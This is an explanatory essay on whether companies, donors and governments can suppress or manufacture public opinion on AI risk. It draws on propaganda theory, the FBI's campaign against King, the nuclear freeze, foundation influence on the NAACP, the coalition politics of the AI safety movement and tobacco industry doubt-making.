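# Whether powerful actors can suppress or shape public opinion on AI risk

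## What does it mean to suppress or shape opinion on AI risk?

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes a large-scale catastrophe, for example by escaping human control or causing human extinction. The AI risk movement is the groups, researchers, donors and citizens who press for slower or more tightly regulated AI because of that danger. For years its members mostly avoided publicity. They took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks to try to change things from inside, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Many feared that publicity would start a race to build the systems that worried them, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. From about 2023 some of them turned to street protests, hunger strikes and publicity campaigns, which brought them into conflict with companies, investors and officials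 who had far more money and power.

People disagree about what those opponents could do. Some think they cannot silence a movement backed by famous scientists, wealthy donors and politicians, because anyone who attacked it would have to take on its allies too. Others think opponents don't need to silence it, because whoever controls advanced AI will control a growing share of what people read, hear and ask about, and can shape what the public believes even while the scientists keep talking. These views are compatible, since a movement that cannot be silenced could still lose public support if most people learned about it from its opponents.

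### Suppression, deceptive persuasion and manufactured consent

Suppression means deterring or preventing people from speaking, organising or reaching an audience, through law, force, surveillance, contracts or loss of income. An AI company would be suppressing opinion if it made departing staff give up their shares unless they agreed not to criticise it.

Deceptive persuasion leaves critics free to speak but misleads the audience about who is talking or why. Its best-known form is astroturfing, paid campaigning disguised as the spontaneous views of ordinary people or independent journalists. The Chinese article *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", Huxiu, 2026) reports that the physicist and video maker Sabine Hossenfelder described an approach of this kind in September 2026. She said a lobbying firm that would not name its client offered her a fee for a pre-scripted video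 warning that AI will destroy humanity. She refused, so there are no payments to trace back to whoever was behind the offer. The article also reports that Build American AI, which campaigns against regulation, bought optimistic posts from creators for $5,000 per post. Those posts are deceptive only if the creators did not disclose the fee, and Hossenfelder believes creators usually don't.

Manufactured consent is public agreement produced without open coercion by those who control what people see and hear. If most news about AI came from product launches and interviews with executives, readers might take rapid development for granted even though nobody had threatened a critic or lied.

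Suppression, astroturfing and manufactured consent leave different kinds of evidence. Victims of suppression can complain, and their complaints may bring them more attention than they had before. An astroturf campaign usually has a funder, and a reporter who identifies the funder can ruin it. Manufactured consent doesn't require a victim or a funder, and from outside it can be very hard to distinguish from opinion that people formed after hearing the arguments. Influential allies also help more against suppression than against manufactured consent. A Nobel laureate can speak up for a sacked researcher, but has much less influence over which stories a thousand editors choose to run.

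Open advocacy does not fit any of these categories, however much money is behind it. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its advertisements are ordinary persuasion if viewers can find out who paid for them. Advertisements from "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors, are closer to deception.

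Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of manipulating public opinion. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes social media accounts that call warnings about AI a "psyop", and finds industry insiders and political groups spreading the charge. Johnston also concedes that many well-funded groups promote the message of AI risk. In *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, the teaching company DeepLearning.AI complains that organisations survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. Testing messages is not deceptive in itself, and publicists have openly recommended it since at least the 1940s.

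### Where the idea of manufactured consent comes from

The American journalist Walter Lippmann popularised the phrase "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He had enlisted as an intelligence officer in 1917, during the First World War. *Public Opinion at 100*, in The Bulwark, recalls that governments and newspapers worked together during that war to spread astonishing lies. *Semantic Tyranny* (Jansen, 2013) summarises the book's argument. Citizens have little time and most public events happen far away, so people judge them by simplified pictures in their heads, and whoever supplies the pictures has power over the judgement. Lippmann was thinking mainly of the press agent, who stands between an organisation and reporters, and whom he called "censor and propagandist, responsible only to his employers". As a remedy, he proposed independent research bodies that would give the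 public and its representatives reliable facts.

Edward Bernays, a publicist who liked to claim Lippmann as an inspiration, took the opposite view of the same techniques. In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), he used the title phrase to mean winning public support for ideas and programmes methodically, with research and proven techniques, much as an engineer plans a bridge. He called this "the very essence of the democratic process". The publicist first researches what the public already believes and whom it listens to. He then picks themes that appeal to people's motives, works through the leaders of clubs, unions, churches and professions, and stages events striking enough for newspapers to report as news. Bernays thought that leaders often could not wait for the public to understand an issue, and admitted that demagogues could use the techniques just as successfully. Jansen shows that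 his position was far from Lippmann's, and that he quoted Lippmann's earlier book selectively, left out its attack on press agents and in one place invented a quotation.

Lippmann and Bernays both had deliberate persuaders in mind. The economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky took the phrase for the title of their book *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), but they argued that a commercial press will favour the views of the powerful even when no one plans it and most journalists are honest.

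Their opening example, from the historians James Curran and Jean Seaton, covers both suppression and manufactured consent. In the early nineteenth century, British governments tried to suppress radical working-class newspapers with libel prosecutions, security bonds and special taxes. The papers survived, but after Parliament repealed the taxes between 1853 and 1869, the radical press declined in a free market. Founding a national weekly had cost under £1,000 in 1837, while a new London daily cost about £50,000 by 1867. Advertisers also had little interest in readers without money. No new local working-class daily appeared for the rest of the century.

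### The five filters, and what they predict for AI

In Herman and Chomsky's propaganda model, news has to pass through five "filters", which tend to remove material that offends powerful interests. They wrote about newspapers and television in the 1980s, so what follows about AI extends their reasoning.

The model's first factor is ownership. Large media companies belong to rich people and corporations with other interests to protect. General Electric, for example, owned the NBC television network while it was heavily involved in nuclear power and arms. If the model is right, an outlet whose owner has money in AI will treat AI mainly as a business story and a proposal to halt development as eccentric. This argument is weaker now that a video maker can reach millions of people without paying for a printing press or a broadcasting licence. When Mullen (2009), in *The Propaganda Model after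 20 Years*, asked whether the internet made the model obsolete, Herman and Chomsky replied that established media dominated news online too, and that their new rivals depended on advertising.

Advertising is the next filter. The *Daily Herald*, a left-leaning British newspaper, closed despite having 4.7 million readers and 8.1% of national daily circulation in its last year. It received only 3.5% of the advertising revenue. Advertisers also avoid programmes that criticise business in general. NBC could not find sponsors for a planned documentary series on environmental problems because the series hinted at corporate or systemic failure, even though many companies were buying advertisements about the environment at the time. This filter would let through stories about one faulty chatbot more easily than stories about the whole AI industry being on a dangerous course.

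The next part of the model is sourcing. Reporters need a steady supply of material from people who sound authoritative, and large organisations provide it cheaply. Herman and Chomsky counted about 150 news releases from the US Air Force for every one from two of the Pentagon's largest nonprofit critics combined. AI companies have a further advantage because outsiders know little about unreleased models beyond what the developers choose to tell them. Herman and Chomsky think respected outsiders who dissent threaten official sources, and that the usual response is "co-opting the experts" by hiring them, funding their research and setting up think tanks to employ them. If the model is right, we should expect AI companies to do the same. The model fits less well with some of the loudest warnings coming from inside the industry. A press that relied on AI executives would report the danger of extinction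 quite often, but it would probably present the executives' own companies as the ones to deal with it.

Herman and Chomsky use the word "flak" for organised complaints, such as letters, lawsuits, threats and campaigns, that make it harder for the media to run a story. The yearly income of Accuracy in Media, a group that attacked American news outlets from the right, grew from $5,000 in 1971 to $1.5 million in the early 1980s, largely through corporate money. Applied to AI, their model predicts that people who publicise the danger will face well-funded attacks on their motives. The hostile threads and possibly planted tabloid stories that Johnston describes look like flak. But they mainly target campaigners and former employees of AI companies, while Herman and Chomsky were concerned with pressure on the media.

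The last filter in 1988 was anticommunism, which made some opinions sound disloyal by linking them to a shared enemy. By 2008 Herman and Chomsky thought faith in the free market and the "war on terror" had largely replaced it. Rivalry with China is the obvious candidate for AI. Under this filter, Americans who call for a pause would be portrayed as helping Beijing, and American outlets would cover Chinese abuses of AI more than similar conduct at home.

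Critics most often object that the model is a conspiracy theory. Herman and Chomsky told Mullen that it needs no conspiracy, because shared sources, copying, built-in bias and fear of stepping out of line produce the same result through the market. That reply is convincing about the mechanism, but two other points they made to Mullen matter more here. The first is that the model describes how the media behave, and they do not try to measure the effect on audiences, which is "variable and uncertain". So even if AI coverage fitted the model perfectly, that would not show that the public had been misled. The second is that the model applies best where elite opinion is united and opponents are disorganised. Elite opinion on AI is divided. Companies disagree in public about regulation, and prominent scientists warn of catastrophe. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by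 October 2026 the industry's super PACs were changing tactics in the face of a backlash from both US parties. The model therefore gives some reason to expect warnings about AI to reach the public, though Herman and Chomsky would add that the press kept largely to the official line on Vietnam and Iraq even after elites split.

### Beliefs, salience, organisation and policy

A powerful actor could try to weaken the AI risk movement without changing anyone's mind, by targeting the issue's salience (how much it matters to people compared with other issues), whether people organise, or what governments do. Bernays separated some of these aims from changing beliefs in 1947, when he wrote that a campaign could convert disbelievers, strengthen attitudes people already held, get sympathisers to act, or disrupt hostile points of view.

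The targets can change independently. Insulate Britain, a climate group that blocked major roads, was unpopular, yet researchers at Social Change Lab credit it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, has had trouble with organisation. Transformer quotes the group's US director, Holly Elmore, as saying in 2024 that its protests were often very small because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) proposes that campaigners raise salience by mobilising people around everyday worries such as jobs, relationships and mental health, to create "policy demand" for measures that would also reduce the larger risks.

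An actor can get the policy it wants even when public opinion is moving against it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 72% of Britons said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. But Britain's AI bill stalled, according to the LessWrong essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, and companies that preferred to have no such law got their way for now. The survey asked about regulation in general, so it is weak evidence of what people believe about catastrophe. The delay also doesn't prove that lobbying worked, since ministers themselves hoped AI would bring economic growth. The essay does blame lobbying for the shelving of a voluntary disclosure scheme in the United States.

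Herman and Chomsky told Mullen that propaganda may be useful even if it persuades or confuses only a substantial minority, because that may be enough for leaders to ignore the majority. A poll alone therefore cannot show whether propaganda is succeeding.

### Who is involved

On the movement's side, the most visible groups are small protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI. Policy nonprofits have larger budgets. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, put $8 million into advertising in 2026, according to Huxiu. Much of the money for this work comes from a few donors who made fortunes in technology, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

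AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic wants stricter rules than the backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Those backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial stake in how fast the industry grows. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of executives and investors gave a combined total of over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes money from donors who want different laws, so it is a better measure of the industry's political influence than of opposition to the AI risk movement.

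Governments are targets of this effort and powerful actors themselves. They can pass or repeal safety laws, and they can investigate or prosecute critics. Their positions change quickly. President Biden signed an order in October 2023 that made AI developers share safety information, and President Trump rescinded it. Journalists report on all the other actors in the dispute and depend on many of them for information, access and advertising.

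## Do influential allies protect a movement?

People who expect the AI risk movement to survive its opponents usually argue that its influential allies will protect it. An influential ally is a person or organization with power, money or standing that backs a movement, such as a senator, a Nobel laureate, a trade union or a rich donor.

1. Allies raise the political cost of repression, because an official who harasses the movement also picks a fight with people who can damage his career.
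2. Allies get the movement into the press. Reporters who would ignore forty strangers with placards will quote the famous scientist standing next to them.
3. Allies pay for lawyers, so opponents cannot win simply by suing until the movement runs out of money.
4. Allies divide the elite. If some judges, legislators and executives sympathise with the movement, its enemies cannot count on their colleagues to cooperate.
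5. Allies make attacks backfire, because they can tell a large audience about an attack that would otherwise go unnoticed.
6. So powerful opponents will either fail to suppress a movement with influential allies or decide that trying would cost too much.

Researchers who study protest have found some support for all five premises. The conclusion goes further than their evidence.

### Where the premises come from

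The political scientist Sidney Tarrow, in *Power in Movement* (1994), counted influential allies among the "political opportunities" that encourage people to protest, together with new access to politics, unstable party alignments and quarrels within the elite. Allies can speak for protesters in court, negotiate for them and make the authorities think twice about using force. In a standard example, Californian farm workers failed to unionize in the late 1940s but succeeded around 1970, and the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Charles Perrow attributed the difference mainly to outsiders. By the second attempt, churches, unions and liberal groups were supporting a national grape boycott, and the federal government sided less reliably with the growers. But Tarrow was mostly explaining when people start to protest, and allies can persuade people that protest is safe even when it isn't.

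Sociologist Doug McAdam's *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (2000 edition) uses the origins of the civil rights movement to develop a general theory that a movement needs a political opening, organisations of its own and a shared belief that it can win. The civil rights movement's opening came partly from Black migration to northern cities, where presidential candidates needed Black votes, and partly from the Cold War, when segregation embarrassed the United States abroad. Its organisations were Black churches, colleges and local branches of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Much of the outside support arrived after protest had begun. If McAdam is right, movements gain allies partly because they are already strong, so we should be careful about treating allies as the cause of that strength.

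The best-known numbers on divided elites come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against about a quarter of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think large, varied crowds explain much of the gap. Their members have friends and relatives among the soldiers, civil servants and business people a government needs, and some of those people then refuse to cooperate. Campaigns were much more likely to win where members of the security forces defected.

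This evidence is a poor guide to AI policy. The campaigns in the data set were trying to topple governments, drive out occupiers or secede. Nonviolent campaigns have also succeeded less often since 2010. Defection is different from an endorsement, such as a celebrity signing an open letter, because a soldier who refuses to shoot takes away something the government needs. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be engineers refusing to train a model.

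David Hess and Brian Martin argue in *Repression, Backfire, and the Theory of Transformative Events* (2006) that an attack backfires only if people see it as unjust and news of it reaches an audience that cares. Attackers can therefore prevent outrage by hiding what they did, disparaging the victim, offering an innocent explanation, setting up an official inquiry that goes nowhere, or intimidating or bribing witnesses. In November 1991, Indonesian soldiers shot mourners at a cemetery in Dili, East Timor. Earlier massacres there had drawn little attention abroad, but this one caused outrage after foreign journalists who saw it smuggled out film. Allies with an audience can also publicize an attack, provided that they find out about it.

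### The civil rights movement and the FBI

The civil rights movement is a good test of the argument, because it had all of these kinds of help and faced determined enemies.

The NAACP's lawyers did protect it, but slowly. In 1956 Alabama obtained a court order that stopped the organisation from operating in the state, and then demanded the names of its members, who could have lost their jobs or been attacked. The Supreme Court let the NAACP keep the names secret in 1958, but Alabama's courts stalled, and the organisation could not work there again until 1964.

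Press coverage helped the civil rights movement most when its opponents were violent in public. In May 1963, police in Birmingham, Alabama, used dogs and fire hoses against young marchers in front of photographers, and President Kennedy proposed a civil rights law the following month. A year earlier in Albany, Georgia, a more careful police chief had filled the jails without beating anyone on camera. Reporters had little to show their readers, and Martin Luther King left without a settlement. Even though the movement had national allies, quiet repression that looked legal worked better against it than violence did.

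King also had allies in the White House, including the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy. But Kennedy gave the FBI permission to tap the phones at King's home and office, according to APM Reports' *King's FBI File*. Agents also bugged his hotel rooms. On the orders of the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, they passed officials, journalists and church leaders material that painted King as a communist dupe and a moral degenerate.

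The stated reason for an ally to agree to this was worry about Soviet influence. In January 1962, according to The New York Review of Books, the FBI warned Kennedy that one of King's senior advisers belonged to the Communist Party. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence work, had reported that he saw no communist threat in King's movement. He then told Hoover what he knew Hoover wanted to hear, and called King the most dangerous Black leader in the country. The National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records* show that the FBI handled the case through its Internal Security Section, part of a division that watched supposed threats to the nation.

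An ally with something to lose may start watching the movement it supports. The Kennedys had tied their civil rights bill to King's reputation, so any scandal about his advisers would have hurt them too. Kennedy also had a reason to keep Hoover happy. The Los Angeles Times' *Kennedys and Hoover* recounts that Hoover wrote that the president's links to gangsters exposed him to blackmail. A week later, Hoover asked Kennedy to approve a wiretap on King's adviser Stanley Levison, and Kennedy did. The timing doesn't prove that Hoover was threatening anyone.

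A Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, uncovered much of this in 1975 and 1976. The Archive quotes its finding that from December 1963 until King's death in 1968 the FBI ran an intensive campaign to "neutralize" him as a civil rights leader. Kennedy had approved the taps on King for a short trial, but Hoover kept them going for years. At a committee hearing, one senator recalled testimony that the FBI had tried to destroy King and replace him with a leader of its own choosing. Nicholas Katzenbach, who was deputy attorney general and then attorney general during some of the campaign, told the senators in *Statement of Nicholas deB. Katzenbach* that its extent had "shocked and appalled" him. If Katzenbach was telling the truth, the FBI hid the extent of the campaign from its nominal superior.

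King was one of many targets of COINTELPRO, a set of secret FBI programmes to disrupt American political groups between 1956 and 1971. The FBI approved more than 2,000 actions, and the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists "maintaining the existing social and political order" among the programmes' purposes. Agents tried to break up marriages, cut off groups' funding and get people sacked. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) concluded that the FBI explicitly meant to deter citizens from joining groups and to stop them from expressing ideas.

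The FBI's campaign against King didn't backfire while he was alive, because few people knew about it. The journalists the FBI approached mostly refused to print its gossip about him, but they didn't tell the public that the FBI was offering it. The FBI ended COINTELPRO only in 1971, after burglars stole files from one of its offices in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers.

The argument's conclusion is false as it stands, because a movement can have friends at the top of government and still suffer years of illegal repression. But allies can still help a movement win. The civil rights movement's allies in government failed to protect King from the FBI's hounding, but during the same period they helped to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Most of the FBI's COINTELPRO actions against Black nationalists targeted the Black Panther Party, which had fewer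 powerful friends than King. That fits the idea that allies help, although the Panthers also carried guns and the FBI might have concentrated on them anyway.

### The nuclear freeze and the charge of serving Moscow

In the early 1980s, a large American movement called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. As with the AI risk movement, its supporters feared a catastrophe that had not happened, scientists lent it authority, and opponents said it would help a foreign rival.

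In October 1982 President Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating sincere supporters of a nuclear weapons freeze, and in November he said that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement. The House Intelligence Committee had already questioned the CIA and the FBI about Soviet propaganda. When it published the testimony that December, its chairman, Edward Boland, said the evidence did not show that the Soviets directed or manipulated the freeze campaign. An FBI report released in 1983 said that Soviet officials and American communists had tried to influence the movement, but the FBI did not believe that they dominated or controlled it.

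The charge did not stop the campaign. In 1982, voters approved the freeze in most of the states that held referendums on it, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. The divided elite mattered a great deal in this case. The movement had senators from both parties, many Catholic bishops and former arms negotiators on its side. The president's opponents also controlled the committee that could question his intelligence agencies, while King never had a comparable public inquiry in his lifetime.

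But the allies also changed what the movement was asking for. The resolution the House passed had so many qualifications that members could read it as support for ordinary arms talks. Within weeks the House also voted to fund the new MX missile, so a politician could vote for both measures and please both sides. David Meyer, a political scientist who wrote a history of the campaign, argued that politicians absorbed it by making its demand milder.

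### How patrons redirect a movement

Allies or opponents co-opt a movement when they draw it into aims or methods that suit them. This can happen without repression, and everyone involved may mean well.

Jenkins and a colleague, Craig Eckert, tested the idea on Black protest in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), comparing newspaper counts of protests with records of foundation grants. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, summarises the results. Protest came first and the grants followed. Donors preferred moderate groups, especially after the mid-1960s, and the money "channeled" organisations towards milder methods. Funding fell after 1973, once disruption had died down, so a movement that became less disruptive to please its donors could lose their support as a result.

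The same study found that some foundations knowingly funded militants, apparently to support them, and that the money did not seem to distract the movement from its Black Power agenda. This is evidence against the idea that donors simply bought off radicals. Herbert Haines, another sociologist, found that militancy had increased the money going to moderates. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2014) praises a handful of foundations for modest but useful support to the movement's main organisations. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in 1977 that formal organisations tame poor people's movements by reducing their power to disrupt. After a long debate, most researchers concluded that organisations do tame movements but sometimes help people win.

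Other patrons also favoured moderate work. The Rockefeller Archive Center records that the Ford Foundation gave its largest civil rights grants to the National Urban League and the NAACP, and that one of its officers preferred "rational" and "constructive" programmes to "the man in the street". Erica Kohl-Arenas told the Niskanen Center that foundations repeatedly steered the farm workers' movement towards providing services and away from radical politics. Jenkins and Perrow used this movement to show the value of allies, but it also shows that some allies want moderation in return.

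The sharpest claim about donors comes from *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019), which argues that a small left-wing foundation, the Garland Fund, "captured" the NAACP by moving it from fighting lynching to fighting segregated schools. Francis read more than 300 sets of NAACP board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and counted mentions of violence, labour, voting and education. Violence was mentioned most every year until 1931, after which mentions of education rose sharply.

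The change followed a new policy at the Fund. Its founder had at first forbidden it to control the groups it paid, but in 1929 its directors stopped accepting applications and began to design projects themselves. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader who sat on the Fund's board, had ranked the campaign against lynching first among his recommendations in 1924 and school funding last. The 1929 plan, worth about $300,000, set aside $10,000 for the campaign against lynching, its smallest item. The directors cut the plan to $100,000 and approved it in 1930 by six votes to five. It now covered schools, railway carriages, juries and housing, but no longer included the campaign against lynching.

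Francis also cites letters from Walter White, another NAACP leader, to the Fund's treasurer. White wrote that if the treasurer explained what he wanted, "I will give you what you want". When he sent the draft, he added that he had "no pride of authorship". Before the Fund, no foundation or donor had given the NAACP as much as $1,000, so White was in a weak position to insist on his own wording.

The legal historian John Fabian Witt thinks the NAACP also influenced the Garland Fund. Ernst (2020), in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, summarises Witt's claim that NAACP leaders quietly turned the Fund's money to plans they already had. Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, points out that the stock market crash cut the grant to barely $30,000, and that the lawsuits received only 3% of the Fund's spending. Many of its directors distrusted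 courts and wanted to pay for labour organising. W.E.B. Du Bois of the NAACP was the first to ask the Fund for money to study Black schools. Adams (2025), in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*, a review of Witt's later book, adds that Johnson and White told the Fund that funding labour organisations was not enough, since Black workers did not dare to organise.

Francis can answer some of these objections. Saying that the NAACP acted strategically leaves out how unequal the two sides were, and Du Bois complained in 1930 that the Fund had cut his magazine out of the grant. The small sum isn't decisive either, because a poor organisation may change course for very little money. But some of her evidence is open to interpretation. She reads White's delay in sending figures as deliberate resistance, though it could have been an ordinary delay. The minutes show when the agenda changed but not why.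 The crash contributed a good deal to the later decision to concentrate on schools alone, which the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, also recommended.

The Fund probably changed the NAACP's priorities, with help from leaders who saw merit in the new ones. It is much harder to say whether that harmed the movement. The lawsuits led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, and nobody knows what another twenty years of campaigning against lynching would have achieved.

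### Who the AI risk movement's allies are

The AI risk movement's allies have different interests and can offer different kinds of protection. The table gives a judgement of what each ally could do, what it would gain and what might drive it away.

| Ally | Could protect against | Stands to gain | Might leave if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | The charge that only cranks worry about AI; the quiet dismissal of colleagues | Influence over policy and money for safety research | Campaigners exaggerate or turn violent |
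| Politicians of the left | Hostile laws; secrecy, through hearings and demands for documents | Votes from people who resent billionaires | Jobs or data centres become the better issue, or the movement seems close to a company |
| Politicians of the right | The charge that AI safety is a left-wing project | Support from voters who distrust big technology companies | Party leaders demand loyalty or the movement starts to look partisan |
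| Unions | The charge that ordinary people don't care; small turnouts | Protection for jobs and bargaining power | Employers offer a good deal on jobs |
| Donors | Legal bills and lost salaries | Progress on a cause they believe in, and influence over it | Political attacks become too costly or their priorities change |
| Anthropic | Claims that no company could live with regulation | A reputation for safety and rules that may hurt rivals more | A proposed law would stop its own work |

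This coalition's main strength is its breadth. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed the same declaration of AI policy priorities, along with unions and a conservative think tank. A Republican administration can easily ignore Sanders, but Bannon is harder to ignore because he speaks to its own voters.

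Influential allies have already won one fight. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* credits popular opposition that reached the Senate through people such as Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. But the Inquirer notes that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. They may defend a state's right to protect children from chatbots but have no interest in whether AI could escape human control.

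Donors both protect the movement and expose it. They can pay a lawyer or a sacked researcher's salary, but Leicht says that senior officials in the Trump administration watch where AI safety money goes and dismiss advice they can trace to its major funders. Francis would also expect capture when a movement depends on a few donors. American foundations have tended to favour expertise and persuading elites over mass engagement, according to HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026), and the people now running the federal government are openly hostile to them. AI safety donors took much the same approach for a decade. It worked while sympathetic officials held power, but it offers much less protection now.

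Anthropic is the most awkward ally. Its executives can tell legislators that a safety rule is workable, and legislators may believe them because they run an AI company. But Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the movement's main donors, were also early investors in Anthropic. The movement's opponents say "doomers" want regulation that favours the company, and these investments make the claim easy to believe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises that company's safety practices, told the Inquirer that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. Anthropic could co-opt the movement in this way even if it is sincere. If the company believes it must build advanced AI to make it safe, it will support many safety laws and oppose a halt.

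Concern for their reputation can make allies cautious about a movement's language. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired the video producer John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words, and he continued campaigning elsewhere. The nonprofit was right to part with him. But an organisation that needs respectable allies will also drop people for much milder remarks, and outsiders will rarely find out.

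### The argument over building a mass movement

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that campaigners should not try to build a popular movement. His main argument, published in September 2025, is that other causes could take over such a movement. He expects technical arguments about loss of control to attract few people, so organisers will have to appeal to people who are angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or big technology companies. Those concerns are easier to understand and act on than loss of control.

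He thinks AI safety is unusually vulnerable to this because its demands have to keep changing. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union held a very mixed crowd together with one fixed demand. If a movement had formed a few years ago around pausing at the level of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, its demand would now be unworkable. AI safety also has no visible measure of success, because nobody can see the risk of extinction falling, whereas road safety campaigners can point to the number of deaths as they move from seat belts to speed limits.

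Leicht also expects organised support to discredit spontaneous support. The senators who killed the moratorium believed that the opposition was genuine, and the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition if they had found AI safety groups organising the calls. This point is weaker than his others, because unions and churches organise their members openly and politicians still take those members' votes seriously. Organising discredits a movement when the organisers hide their role, as in astroturfing, and the movement can avoid that by saying who is paying.

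His warning about extremists is harder to dismiss. Militants can help moderates if the public can tell them apart, but AI safety groups are small, little known and often share funders. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and other industry figures blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". After such an episode, a cautious scientist or senator might well decide that associating with these groups isn't worth the risk.

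Leicht would rather see separate groups with narrow causes. Such groups are harder to capture, and a scandal in one would do less harm to the others. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material.

Supporters of a mass movement reply that persuading elites has already been tried. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. If people worried about extinction stay out, the law won't address their concern. Staying out doesn't prevent capture either, because populist politicians are already leading the backlash against AI. And since the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, the issue may need support from people who care more about other causes. McCoy and Leicht agree that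 a coalition would spend most of its time on other things, but they disagree about whether extinction risk would be taken more seriously without one.

PauseAI's American branch has a partial defence against capture. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that people can join for any reason as long as they agree with the group's proposed solutions. This keeps the demand fixed while members' motives vary, as in the campaign to leave the EU. It works only if a pause remains the right demand, and Leicht doubts that any single demand will stay right. De Simone also admits that polarisation could undo the effort. Climate change became a partisan issue in the United States as the green movement grew, and a movement that lost its allies in one party would be vulnerable whenever that party held power.

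The case for a mass movement looks stronger given how the civil rights movement survived. When its allies hesitated or spied on it, it still had churches, colleges and local branches that did not depend on them. The AI risk movement has very few such institutions. A protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Unions could bring far more, but their members would march mainly to protect their jobs and might stop once they had won that protection.

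## Have industries held back public concern about dangers before?

Doctors, leading scientists and eventually government bodies concluded that tobacco and fossil fuels were dangerous, but companies went on selling them for decades. Leaks, lawsuits and reporters later exposed many of the companies' internal papers, so historians know unusually well what the companies were trying to do. It is harder to establish how much difference their efforts made.

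### How cigarette makers created doubt

Studies linking smoking to lung cancer alarmed American cigarette makers in 1953. On 14 December, Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, gathered the heads of the biggest companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. They turned to Hill & Knowlton, the country's most influential public relations firm, whose head, John Hill, had quit smoking for his health about ten years earlier.

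*How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) recounts that Hill rejected advertising because everyone knows that advertisers want to sell something. He also thought it short-sighted to attack the researchers personally or just assure people that cigarettes were safe. The public trusted scientists because they seemed disinterested, so Hill wanted the industry to have scientists of its own.

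The tobacco companies began by paying for research. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran for them, and placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to investigate tobacco and look after their customers. This made them look responsible and gave them a reason to tell everyone to wait for the results. Scientists can always do another study, so the companies could ask for more evidence indefinitely.

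They also supplied experts. Hill's staff looked for scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer, distrusted statistics or had another theory of what caused the disease. William Reinhoff, whom newspapers called a "famous lung cancer specialist", sat on the committee's scientific board. In late 1954 he told *The Washington Post* that he did not believe smoking had anything to do with lung cancer, and he suggested that bus exhaust and better diagnosis explained the rise in cases. Headlines that week included "Experts Advise—Smoke All You Want", according to the notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a book about the history of denial.

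Journalists' habit of quoting both sides also helped hold back public concern. A reporter writing about a new cancer study could call someone like Reinhoff for balance. Readers had no easy way to tell whether he spoke for half of his profession or for a handful of people, so the article could mislead them even if every sentence in it was accurate.

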